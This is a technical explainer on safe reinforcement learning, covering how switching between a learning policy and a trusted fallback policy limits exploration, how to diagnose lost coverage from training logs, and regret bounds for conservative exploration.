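# Policy switching and exploration in safe reinforcement learning

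## Learning beside a safe fallback policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or some other system, learns by trial and error. It shifts towards behaviour that has earned more reward. Safe reinforcement learning limits the harm this can do, and in many applications the limits must hold during training as well as afterwards. Policy switching is one way to enforce them. An engineer pairs the learning controller with a trusted one, and a test determines which one controls the system.

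Every handover to the trusted controller also deprives the learning controller of experience. This hardly matters when handovers are rare, but frequent handovers can slow or stall learning, often in the situations where the agent had the most to learn.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg, and not only a simulated one. One policy, the learner, chose how the robot walked. When the robot came close to falling, a fallback policy (also called a backup, recovery or prior policy) took over, steadied it, and handed control back. In one task, the learner had to find a gait that used little energy. After 45 minutes of training data, its gait used 34% less energy than the robot's standard trot, and the robot had not fallen.

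*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement, pairing a learner with a recovery controller on three simulated systems, one of which is a Unitree quadruped. Its comparisons include a version of the 2022 method.

### The vocabulary of learning

The **state** is the description of the situation that a policy uses to choose an action. For the A1, it included the body's height, tilt and velocities. An **action** is the policy's choice, here a change in stepping frequency, in the share of time a leg spends in the air, or in the legs' relative timing. A **policy** is the rule that maps states to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. After each action, the agent receives a **reward**, a number that scores the step. In the energy task, the reward was higher when the robot used less energy.

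An **episode** is one attempt from start to finish. Yang and colleagues collected ten attempts, 4,000 steps in all, before each update of the learner in the energy task. The **value function** gives the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect from a state $s$ until the episode ends after $H$ steps:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) \,\middle|\, s_1 = s\right]$$

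Many papers also discount later rewards, so that a reward far in the future counts for less.

**Exploration** means giving up reward now for knowledge that may pay later. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for this reason nobody can vouch for the learner's early policies, when it knows least and tries things almost at random. **Regret** adds up what those policies cost. If $\pi_k$ is the policy that acts in episode $k$ and $V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy, regret over $K$ episodes is

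$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*} - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

If the best gait carries the robot 10 metres per episode and the robot has averaged 7 metres over 200 episodes, its regret is 600 metres. When a safety requirement rules out some policies, regret should be measured against the best policy that remains. **Sample efficiency** measures how few episodes or steps the learner needs before its policy comes within a chosen distance of the best. A learner can have modest regret and poor sample efficiency if a decent fallback policy controls the robot most of the time, because the robot then loses little reward per episode but also learns little.

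On-policy learning improves a policy using data that the same policy has just produced. SafeExplorer builds on proximal policy optimization, a widely used on-policy algorithm whose updates become incorrect when another policy chose some of the actions.

Off-policy learning can also use data from other policies, including the fallback policy and older versions of the learner. It has to correct for the differences between those policies and the current learner, for instance by weighting each recorded action by how much more or less likely the learner is to choose it than the policy that chose it was.

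Training with a fallback policy yields mixed-policy data, in which some steps come from the learner and some from the fallback policy. The fallback rate is the share of steps that come from the fallback policy. An engineer can read it from the training log.

### Two kinds of safety requirement

The more common requirement is a budget. Besides the reward there is a cost, which in the robot's case is 1 when the body drops below 0.1 metres and 0 otherwise. A **constrained Markov decision process** asks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost per episode stays within a limit. In the notation of Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with $V_r$ for expected reward, $V_c$ for expected cost and $\xi$ for the limit:

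$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \xi$$

The limit $\xi$ is the safety budget.

Such a budget permits failures as long as they are rare enough on average. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, a budget of 0.01 allows one fall in every hundred episodes for as long as the robot runs, or a hundred falls in 10,000 episodes. The average also does not show how bad a single episode is. If the cost counts the steps that the robot spends in a forbidden state, one such step in every hundred episodes uses the same budget as a hundred such steps in one episode out of 10,000. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to budgets because they leave room for rare catastrophes on individual runs.

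A budget can also fail to cover training. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes a constrained Markov decision process, which restricts which policy counts as optimal, from a requirement to keep up with an existing policy, which restricts the learning algorithm. A robot could fall constantly for a week of training and still solve the constrained problem if it then walked within budget. Yang and colleagues start from a budget but require all of training to stay within it.

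The stricter requirement is a hard rule. There is a set $\mathcal{F}$ of failure states, and the agent must never enter it:

$$\Pr\left[s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\right] = 1$$

This rule forbids every listed failure, however rare, but permits anything the designer left off the list, such as a worn motor or a gait that makes no progress. In practice, it also forbids any state from which a listed failure is unavoidable. For example, no controller can save a robot that has tipped too far, so a rule against falling must also keep the robot from tipping that far. Oh and colleagues therefore work with the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever. They assume that every episode starts inside that set and that a mechanism exists to keep the agent there.

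Those are large assumptions for a real robot. Daneshmand and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee the hard rule during training without prior knowledge of how the system moves, so they aim for as few falls as possible. Consistent with that aim, the A1 did not fall in the energy task and fell only a few times (fewer than five) in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs.

A constraint between the budget and the hard rule limits the probability that the agent enters a forbidden state at any point in an episode. The probability of at least one visit cannot exceed the expected number of visits, so a budget of 0.01 on expected visits also keeps this probability at or below 1%. The bound applies to a single episode. If the probability is 1% in each of a thousand independent episodes, at least one failure is almost certain.

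### Where control changes hands

The switch can happen in the middle of an episode. On the A1, the fallback policy took over when the body was lower than 0.2 metres or higher than 0.3 metres, when it tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or when it moved sideways or rolled too fast. A fall meant a height below 0.1 metres, so the fallback policy had some room to act.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned test instead of fixed thresholds. A neural network estimates the probability that the learner's proposed action will lead to a violation later, and the fallback policy acts whenever the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

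Both designs are close relatives of the **safety filter**, a monitor that checks what the learner is about to do and replaces or alters it if it looks unsafe. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, break a typical filter down into a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when to intervene. With $a_t^{L}$ for the action that the learner proposes at step $t$, $a_t^{F}$ for the fallback policy's action and $m$ for the safety margin, the **switching rule** is

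$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{L} & \text{if } m(s_t, a_t^{L}) \ge m_{\min} \\ a_t^{F} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The methods differ largely in how they define the margin $m$. In SafeExplorer it depends only on the state, and the learner acts only while the body is within a set distance of its upright pose. In Recovery RL it also depends on the proposed action, so the learner may be allowed to take some actions in a given state but not others. This can give the learner more freedom to act near the edge of the safe region, provided the risk estimate is reasonably accurate.

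The rule as written has no memory, so it can return control to the learner as soon as the robot is back in a safe state. Yang and colleagues warn that the two policies may then alternate rapidly, which hinders exploration. They added a separate condition for handing control back.

The switch can also happen between episodes. Here the fallback policy runs from start to finish, and the name for it is then a **baseline policy**. It might be the controller that a company already uses and would like to improve on. Garcelon and colleagues have their algorithm compute an exploring policy before each episode and check whether running it could push total performance too far below what the baseline policy would have earned. The formula has the same two cases, now with whole policies in them:

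$$\pi_k = \begin{cases} \tilde{\pi}_k & \text{if the guaranteed performance stays above the limit} \\ \pi_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tilde{\pi}_k$ is the exploring policy and $\pi_b$ the baseline policy.

How much a learner can explore depends on whether the limit applies to the running total or to each episode. Suppose the baseline policy walks a robot 10 metres per episode and the limit is 90% of that. Under a limit on the running total, nine baseline episodes earn 90 metres, which is all that ten episodes require, so the robot may go nowhere in the tenth. Garcelon and colleagues use this type of limit, which lets an algorithm build up a surplus and then use it to explore. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the policy in every episode to have an expected value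 above the limit, with high probability over the whole of training. In the example, the expected distance in each episode must be at least 9 metres, however well the earlier ones went. The paper justifies the stricter version with the case of a robot learning to walk, where good earlier episodes don't make up for a broken leg. The difference between the baseline policy's value and the limit, 1 metre here, is the **slack**, and it is the most expected distance the learner can give up in an episode to explore. Because the limit applies to an expected value, a single episode can still turn out badly.

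The trusted policy has an easier task when switching happens only between episodes. If the robot returns to the same start each time, the baseline policy only has to repeat its usual behavior, whereas a fallback policy that takes over mid-episode must cope with whatever position the learner has left the robot in. However, switching only between episodes means the trusted policy cannot take over during an episode to stop a fall.

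A search for "switching cost" mostly finds work on a different subject. In *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019) use the term for how much an algorithm changes its own policy from one episode to the next, which need not involve a fallback policy. They want to limit these changes for practical reasons. In medicine, for example, each new treatment policy may need a fresh approval. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the term in this sense, and *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to learning from recorded data, places the subject under "low adaptive learning".

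### Why switching and exploration pull apart

To improve, the learner has to visit states and try actions whose results are unknown. A cautious switching rule tends to forbid these because nobody has shown them to be safe.

The conflict is clearest in algorithms that explicitly track their uncertainty. Many explore through **optimism**, valuing an unknown option at the best the data allow so that the learner tries it. Safety requires **pessimism**, which values the same option at the worst the data allow. Li and colleagues need both an upper bound to choose where to explore and a lower bound to show that the policy they run is safe.

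Suppose the robot with the 9-metre limit has barely tried a longer stride, and its data are compatible with anything from 2 to 14 metres per episode. The long stride is the best thing to try next if we assume 14 metres, but the limit rules it out if we assume 2. More data would narrow the range, but the most direct way to get them is to walk with the long stride.

The deadlock can be partial. If control can switch within an episode, the robot may begin the long stride and hand over to the fallback policy only if its body starts to tip, so the learner at least gets the first part of the movement. How much it gets depends on the switching rule. In the first update of a task in which the A1 had to walk with its feet close together, Yang and colleagues' rule gave the fallback policy 6.8% of the steps, while Recovery RL gave it 75.6%. The robot did not fall under either rule, so Recovery RL's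 extra caution prevented no falls in that update and left the learner with about a quarter of the steps instead of more than nine tenths. This result comes from one update on one robot and was reported by Yang and colleagues, who developed the rule that did better. They attribute the gap to a risk estimate that had been trained in simulation on worst-case behaviour.

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter that intervenes only where necessary does not lower the performance the agent can eventually reach, but the proof does not establish how long that takes. On the A1 robot, the time varied greatly between tasks. The fallback rate fell from 20% to nearly zero as the robot learned its efficient gait. In two-leg balancing, the rate started at about 82.5% and was still 67.5% when the experiment ended.

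## Finding what the switch keeps out of the data

The fallback rate measures how many steps the learner lost, but not which ones. Losing 5% of its steps in situations it already handles well has almost no effect on learning, but if it loses the same 5% at the start of a turn it has never completed, it may never learn to turn. An engineer therefore also needs to know the **coverage** of the data, meaning the range of states and actions it contains.

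### How coverage shrinks

The switch most directly keeps data out by interrupting the learner's path. When the fallback policy takes over, the learner's attempt often ends, and that episode contains no data from further along the path.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, measured the switch's effect on a simulated cart that had to balance a pole while driving to randomly chosen positions. They first trained a fallback policy for 2 million steps, which then took over whenever its estimates showed that it might need too long to steady the system, or that the system was too close to a limit. Over 12 training runs of 500,000 steps each, the cart reached about 70% of its goals on average, compared with about 98% for a learner without a switch. The switch kept the cart away from goals near the ends of the track. Some goals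 lay up to 2.16 metres from the centre, and the cart failed if it moved more than 2.4 metres from it.

Lost learning accounts for only part of that gap, because a switch that stops the cart short of a goal can lower the success rate even when the learned policy could have reached it. The same method barely lowered a simulated drone's average success. This may be partly because the drone's goals stayed at least 0.4 metres from its limits, compared with 0.24 metres for the cart.

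The fallback policy's steps are a poor replacement for the missing ones, because it may need only one or two actions to restore safety. In *The Actor-Advisor* (2019), a robot drives around on a table, and near the edge the fallback policy turns it until it no longer faces the drop. More handovers of this kind only give the learner more recordings of the robot turning away.

A policy that runs for whole episodes can also visit very few states. *Finding Safe Zones of policies Markov Decision Processes* (2022) looks for small sets of states that contain most of a policy's paths. In a grid world, 14% of the states contained more than 85% of one policy's paths. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, rule out the simplest remedy, which is to run the baseline policy until the data are good enough, because that policy does not visit all the states and actions that the learner needs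 to know about.

### A state 20 steps away

A small calculation shows how fast interruptions add up. Suppose an informative state lies 20 steps from the start and the learner heads straight for it. At each step, the fallback policy takes over and ends the attempt with probability $q$. The learner arrives only if it gets through all 20 steps, so the chance of arrival and the expected number of episodes needed for $n$ visits are

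$$P_{\text{arrive}} = (1-q)^{20}, \qquad N = \frac{n}{(1-q)^{20}}$$

With $q = 0.05$, the learner reaches the state in about 36% of episodes and needs about 279 episodes for a hundred visits. With $q = 0.2$, it reaches the state in about 1.15% of episodes and needs about 8,674. Making interruptions four times as frequent therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by 31. It also concentrates the data in the early steps of episodes, because with $q = 0.2$ the learner still reaches a state only 10 steps away in about 11% of episodes.

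The formula assumes that an interruption is equally likely at every step. In practice, interruptions cluster near the edge of the safe region, so the chance of arrival is the product of the chances of getting through each step. One step with an 80% chance of interruption cuts arrivals to 20% even if the other 19 steps are never interrupted, and the average fallback rate can still look harmless.

In the extreme case, the rule always fires somewhere on every route to the state, so the learner can never reach it, however long it trains. For example, if a movement requires the learner to tilt the body by 20 degrees, a threshold of 15 degrees like the A1's will always keep that movement out of the learner's data.

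### Why the unknown stays unknown

So far $q$ has been a fixed number. Many switching rules instead depend on a state's estimated risk, which depends on how often the learner has visited that state.

When an algorithm estimates an average from $n$ independent samples, the uncertainty shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Bura and colleagues apply this to the safety cost of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Their algorithm plans with a deliberately pessimistic cost:

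$$\bar{c}(s,a) = \hat{c}(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{L}{n(s,a)}} + H\,\beta_p(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the average cost observed so far, $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits (with a minimum of 1), and $L$ grows only slowly with the size of the problem. The last term covers uncertainty about where the action leads. It is the episode length $H$ times a width $\beta_p$ that also shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. An action that has never done harm can therefore have a high cost estimate simply because the data contain few examples of it.

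The square-root term falls to a tenth of its one-visit value after 100 visits and to a twentieth after 400. In the 20-step example, 400 visits take about 1,116 episodes at $q = 0.05$ and about 34,700 at $q = 0.2$.

If the switching rule lets the learner into a state only once the uncertainty there has fallen to that tenth, the learner is in the same deadlock as the robot with the untried long stride. It needs a hundred visits to reduce the uncertainty that far, but the rule blocks the first one, so the log never contains anything that could contradict the estimated risk.

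Real algorithms can come close to this. Bura and colleagues implemented an earlier method that combined optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, and found it so pessimistic that it chose the baseline policy for long stretches. Its regret grew linearly over many samples, although in theory the growth would eventually slow.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) counts a state as known if it is close enough to a stored example of safe behaviour. An agent that follows a policy built from these examples always stays in known states, so following the policy alone never adds new ones.

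In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) work out what it takes to break the loop. They assume a deterministic environment and a model that lists, for every state and action, a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The learner may act only inside a permitted zone, and none of the next states listed for its actions there lies outside the zone. They prove that once the zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if a better model rules out a listed next state for some action outside the zone. Because all the data come from inside the zone, they must also carry information about what happens outside it. To make this possible, Yang, Zheng and Li assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results.

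A robot must not tilt by more than 15 degrees, and its engineer knows that each extra centimetre of stride adds at most 2 degrees. If a 30 cm stride tilts the body by 5 degrees, a 35 cm stride will tilt it by at most 15, so the robot may try it. If the measured tilt at 35 cm is only 7 degrees, the robot may then try strides of up to 39 cm. Without the engineer's knowledge, even a 31 cm stride might exceed the limit, so the robot would stay at 30 cm.

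This expansion stops at what Yang, Zheng and Li call an equilibrium, where the model allows no larger zone and data from the zone can't improve the model. With finitely many states and actions, their idealised procedure reaches it in a finite number of rounds. The final zone can still be smaller than the truly safe one, and it can miss safe behaviour on the far side of a gap. If strides between 45 and 55 cm make the robot fall but a 60 cm gait is stable, a robot that lengthens its stride little by little will never find that gait. More episodes don't help here either. The engineer has to supply something new, such as a tighter bound on how quickly the tilt can change or a safe way to start in the other region.

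### When a switch adds information

Without an interruption, the learner would often have fallen over before reaching the informative state, but the losses described so far assume that it would have got there.

If a robot without a switch falls with probability 0.15 at each step, and a fall ends the episode, it reaches the state 20 steps away in about 3.9% of episodes. A somewhat overcautious switch might prevent every fall but fire with probability 0.2 per step. If every handover ends the attempt, arrivals drop to 1.15%. But if the fallback policy steadies the robot and the learner can carry on from where it was after three out of four handovers, the effective $q$ is 0.2/4 = 0.05 and arrivals rise to 36%, about nine times as many as without the switch.

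So a switch that prevents falls can improve coverage, but only if the learner gets control back in a useful place. A switch that ends the attempt every time cannot beat the falls it prevents, because it has to fire at least as often as the robot would have fallen. (The comparison leaves out what the learner might gain from the fallback policy's steps, and the time and damage that a real fall costs.)

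Several experiments have found faster learning under a safety filter. The clearest case in which failures ended the unfiltered learner's episodes comes from Oh and colleagues, who trained a simulated car on two tasks with five random seeds per method. When the car had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall, the learner with a filter converged substantially faster than the one without. The filter helped much less when the car had to reach a goal while avoiding pillars. Their explanation is that driving faster around the circle leads to more crashes, whereas the shortest way to the goal often avoided the obstacles anyway. The filter simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, to check that the car could still stop safely. The learner did not converge as fast on the circle with a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety instead.

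In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, again with five seeds per method. With filtered actions and safe starting states, the learner reached 80% of its final return (its total reward per episode) ten times faster than with standard training. It passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, after 2.5 times fewer steps. Longer episodes cannot explain this gain, because violations did not end episodes in either version. But the unfiltered learner violated the constraints in 82.8% of its training steps, compared with about 0.2% under the filter, so most of the unfiltered learner's data came from flight that the constraints ruled out.

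The safe starting states also improved learning considerably on their own, so the improvement was not all due to the filter. Training took fewer steps but not less computing time, because each step took about five times as long with the full set of modifications. This matters less on a real drone, where flying takes longer than computing.

In Pranger and Könighofer (2026), *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the unprotected learner had even more trouble. It had to reach a goal in a grid world without being caught by an adversary, and over five runs it never learned an effective way to avoid capture. A learner with a shield quickly learned to reach the goal. The shield removed risky actions from the learner's options and had no fallback policy. It used a model of the environment that already included the adversary, so some of the shielded learner's advantage came from knowledge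 that the other learner could acquire only by getting caught.

These gains are consistent with the loss on the cart track, because a filter can let the learner explore more in each episode while permanently keeping it out of one region. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the safe agents explored much more of the state space per episode because they mostly avoided situations where they would have got stuck. The same paper acknowledges that an agent with any guarantee of safety may be unable to explore the whole space.

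The effect of removing the filter also differs between experiments. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents that lost their shield after 1,000 episodes still performed better than agents that had never had one, because they had already found a reward that was hard to find by chance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, however, found that the return of their best filtered quadrotor fell from about 214 to about 31 without the filter. Another version, trained with a heavier penalty for needing correction, averaged about 211 with or without it. A good score with the filter on can therefore hide a large gap in what the learner knows, which a test in simulation with the filter off will reveal.

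### Reading the loss from training logs

For each step, the log should contain the state, the action the learner proposed, the action the system executed, and the policy that chose it. Many logs lack one of the two actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording the distance between the two actions, because a safety filter can turn many proposals into the same safe action. If a robot's learner proposes ten different turns and the filter replaces each with braking, the proposals look like exploration even though the robot only braked.

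The fallback rate over time is the easiest thing to plot. On the cart track, the fallback policy produced most of the early data and its share shrank as the learner improved, which is the pattern to hope for. A rate that stays high, as in the A1's two-leg balancing, means the learner is still collecting only a small part of the experience.

A falling rate is harder to interpret, because the learner may have become competent near the switching boundary or may have stopped going there. To tell which, one can group the learner's own steps by how close they came to triggering the switch, and count the steps in each group at every update. If a walking robot's fallback rate falls from 20% to 1% while the number of steps with a tilt between 10 and 15 degrees falls from 600 per update to 5, the robot has learned to stay upright rather than to handle a tilt. That is fine if the task needs nothing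 more. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) uses the term "exploration paralysis" for an agent that keeps moving around familiar territory while its objective lies outside, for instance because the penalty for uncertainty outweighs what it expects to learn.

Running the task with a controller that already works can show whether the task needs the missing region. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a scripted expert can solve the task at all. A second run with the switching rule turned on is also useful. If the expert succeeds only without the rule, the rule is probably blocking the task and longer training is unlikely to help. If it succeeds both times, a safe route exists and the learner has not found it.

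The next thing to check is where the handovers happen. If they are spread over many states and the places change from week to week, the learner is probably still making progress. Repeated triggers at the same few states are a worse sign, especially if the learner keeps proposing the same action there. Oh et al. link rapid alternation between the two policies to learners that don't account for their filter. The learner may be getting no useful signal from steps where the filter overrules it.

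The same records give an estimate of $q$ for the 20-step formula. It is the share of the learner's steps toward the state that ended in a handover from which the learner did not resume. It's better to estimate $q$ separately for each stretch of the path. If 400 out of 500 attempts end at the same doorway, relaxing the rule anywhere else will gain very little.

Uncertainty should be plotted last, beside the visit counts. A common measure is the disagreement between several networks that learn from the same data but start from different random values. In a typical failure of the cart, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues found that the fallback policy's networks disagreed sharply just before the mistake. They took this as a sign that the fallback policy had had little training in those situations.

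If uncertainty falls in the middle of the safe region but both uncertainty and visit counts stay level near the boundary, the learner is probably caught in a loop of avoidance, where uncertainty keeps it away from the boundary and the lack of visits keeps it uncertain. If visits near the boundary quadruple, uncertainty there should fall by about half. If it doesn't, a shortage of visits is not the main problem. Networks also sometimes agree about states that none of them has seen, so low disagreement about unvisited states doesn't show that their predictions are accurate.

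Uncertainty may persist because the filter cannot tell safe situations from dangerous ones. This can happen when it works from a compressed version of a camera image that leaves out, say, the position of an obstacle. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose measuring this problem from logged steps. They label each step by whether the fallback policy could still recover afterwards, then group steps with similar filter inputs and similar actions into cells. The "overlap" is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a dangerous step. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe steps in order to refuse all the dangerous ones in the data.

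If 150 out of 1,000 safe steps share a cell with a dangerous one, such a filter has to refuse at least 15% of safe behaviour, whatever its threshold. This figure depends on cell size. If the cells are so small that every step has its own, the overlap is zero, so overlaps are comparable only at the same cell size. A filter that distinguishes between steps in the same cell may also refuse fewer safe steps than the bound implies. In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of giving a filter its inputs. A separate image encoder trained only on the safety labels had the lowest overlap. Its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

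## Estimating the cost in extra episodes

An engineer can see from training logs where the switch removes data, but planning a training run also requires knowing how many more episodes the learner will need as a result. Theorists can estimate this number for problems with finitely many states and actions, because an algorithm can then keep a separate count and estimate for every state-action pair. Most of their results cover the case where the policy switches only between episodes and the baseline policy's performance is known. The estimates are only orders of magnitude, but they show which quantities the number of extra episodes depends on.

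### Saving up reward before exploring

The simplest case is a bandit, a problem where each episode is a single action. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) requires the running total of reward to stay close to what a default action would have earned. Its algorithm tracks a surplus, the reward earned so far minus the reward the limit requires. (The papers call this a budget, but it is separate from the safety budget, which limits cost.) With the 90% limit from the walking example, if the default action earns 10, taking it adds 1 to the surplus, and taking an action that earns 4 subtracts 5.

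The reward from a new action isn't known beforehand, so the algorithm uses the data to calculate the lowest surplus that trying it could leave. It plays the default action unless that surplus is positive.

Garcelon and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning in 2020. Their main algorithm, CUCRL2, controls a system that runs on without resets, such as a warehouse. It divides time into phases and goes through four steps at the start of each one:

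1. It uses all the data so far, including the baseline policy's, to compute a range for every reward and every transition probability.
2. It finds the policy with the highest average reward under the most favourable model within those ranges. This is the optimistic policy.
3. It computes the lowest average reward that the same policy could earn under any model within the ranges.
4. It adds this low estimate to those for earlier phases. If the total meets the limit, it runs the optimistic policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline policy.

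A phase ends when the number of visits to some state-action pair has roughly doubled, or when the phase is one step longer than the previous one. The second condition matters for safety because the test in step 4 has to allow for the whole time a bad policy might run.

Apart from a small term for numerical error, the test before phase $m$ amounts to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(T_j\,g_j^{-} - w_j\right) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(T\,g_b + w_b\right)$$

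Here $T_j$ is the length of phase $j$, $g_j^-$ is the lowest plausible average reward per step of the policy in that phase, and $T$ is the total number of steps. The baseline policy earns $g_b$ per step on average, and $\alpha$ is the share of its reward that the limit allows the learner to give up. The terms $w_j$ and $w_b$ account for the state in which a policy starts.

Bandits need no such allowance, because the default action earns the same on average whenever the algorithm plays it. In a system with states, the baseline policy's reward depends on the state in which it takes over. Suppose a shop's baseline reordering policy normally earns 10 a month and the limit is again 90%, which requires 9 a month. If the learner has let the stock run out, the baseline policy has to pay to refill the shelves and earns only 7 in its first month back. The surplus therefore falls by 2 that month, even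 though the baseline policy is in control.

The allowance can be large. Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline policy earned an average of 0.565 a month, against 0.603 for the best policy, and the starting state could change the baseline's total reward by up to 0.651. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a month under the baseline policy adds only 0.0565 to the surplus. A baseline phase must therefore last at least 12 months to offset its own allowance, and shorter phases lower the surplus counted in the test.

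The simulation ran for 70,000 months (almost 6,000 years), and the results are averages over 100 runs. CUCRL2 first followed the baseline policy, then alternated between the two policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2, the same algorithm without a limit. The first stage was shorter when $\alpha$ was larger. CUCRL2 never broke the limit, whereas UCRL2 broke it in a large share of the first 15,000 months, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

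Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the limit at every step and its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, as UCRL2's does. The limit applies to the expected reward of the policies CUCRL2 has chosen. No algorithm could guarantee a limit on the reward actually earned, because even the best policy can earn little by chance.

The proof assumes that the engineer knows the baseline policy's average reward and how much its starting state matters. It also assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. This second assumption can hold in a warehouse, but it fails for a robot that can break its leg, because the robot can't return to the states it was in before the break.

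The time spent on the baseline policy can also grow as $\sqrt{T}$, whereas in a bandit it stays constant. Resets remove much of this difference. If every episode has the same length and starts in the same state, the learner cannot leave the baseline policy in a bad state for the next episode. In that case, Garcelon and colleagues show that the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

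### A price the learner pays once

Any algorithm that keeps its running total above such a limit has to pay a minimum price. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that on the hardest problems of a given size, regret over $K$ episodes is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} \;+\; \frac{H^3SA\,D}{\kappa(\kappa+D)}$$

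$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. $\kappa$ is the slack, measured in reward per episode. $D$ is the baseline policy's shortfall, the best policy's expected reward per episode minus the baseline's. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

The first term comes from learning itself and would be there without the limit. It keeps growing, but by less with each episode. The second term comes from the limit and does not contain $K$, so it stays the same however long training continues.

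To see why, consider how an exploring episode changes the surplus. A policy that matched the best one would add $\kappa + D$, because it beats the baseline policy by $D$ and the limit lies another $\kappa$ lower. A worse policy adds less by exactly the amount of its regret. After $t$ exploring episodes with total regret of about $\sqrt{H^3SA\,t}$, the surplus has changed by

$$(\kappa + D)\,t - \sqrt{H^3SA\,t}$$

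This is negative at first, while the learner's policies are poor. As the learner's regret per episode shrinks, each new episode eventually adds to the surplus. The deficit is greatest at $t = H^3SA/4(\kappa+D)^2$, where it equals $H^3SA/4(\kappa+D)$. Once the baseline policy has earned enough to cover this deficit, the learner can keep exploring indefinitely.

With episodes of 10 steps, 20 states and 2 actions, $H^3SA$ is 40,000. If the best policy earns 8 per episode, the baseline policy earns 6 and the limit is 5.5, then $D$ is 2 and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The deficit peaks at 4,000 after 1,600 exploring episodes and returns to zero by about episode 6,400. Each baseline episode adds 0.5 to the surplus, so covering the deficit in advance takes 8,000 baseline episodes, each with a regret of 2.

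The published formula drops the factor of 4 and gives 32,000 baseline episodes and a regret of 64,000. The first term reaches 64,000 after about 102,000 episodes. The limit therefore adds relatively little regret in a run of a million episodes, but in a run of 50,000 it adds more than learning does.

The number of baseline episodes is the one-off term divided by $D$. The table shows how it changes with the slack and the shortfall when $H^3SA$ is 40,000.

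| Slack $\kappa$ | Shortfall $D$ | Baseline episodes | One-off regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13,000 | 27,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 71,000 | 142,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Halving the slack from 0.5 to 0.25 slightly more than doubles the number of extra episodes. The first term then catches up at about 506,000 episodes instead of 102,000. When the slack is large compared with the shortfall, halving it comes closer to quadrupling the number of extra episodes.

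The last row is less intuitive. An engineer who replaces a mediocre baseline policy with one close to the best policy, and tightens the limit to match, should expect to lose less reward but run the baseline for longer. The better baseline leaves little room for improvement, so even a well-trained learner adds hardly anything to the surplus, and the baseline has to earn almost all of it.

These figures omit constants, and the matching upper bounds also omit logarithmic factors. The factor of 4 alone raises the estimate from 8,000 to 32,000 episodes, so the formula is better for comparing two designs than for predicting when training will finish. The formula also describes the hardest problem of each size. Real problems usually have more structure, such as neighbouring states that behave alike, and a learner that exploits it will need fewer episodes.

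The proof also applies only to runs that are long enough, which means at least about 33,600 episodes in the example with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $D = 2$. In the model that Yang, Wu and colleagues use for problems with finitely many states, a baseline episode gives a fixed reward and ends immediately, so it builds surplus but the learner gets no information from it. If a real baseline policy passes through states that matter for the task, its episodes also provide useful information, and fewer extra episodes may be needed. If it visits few such states, as in the examples of poor coverage above, the assumption that baseline episodes provide no information is nearly accurate.

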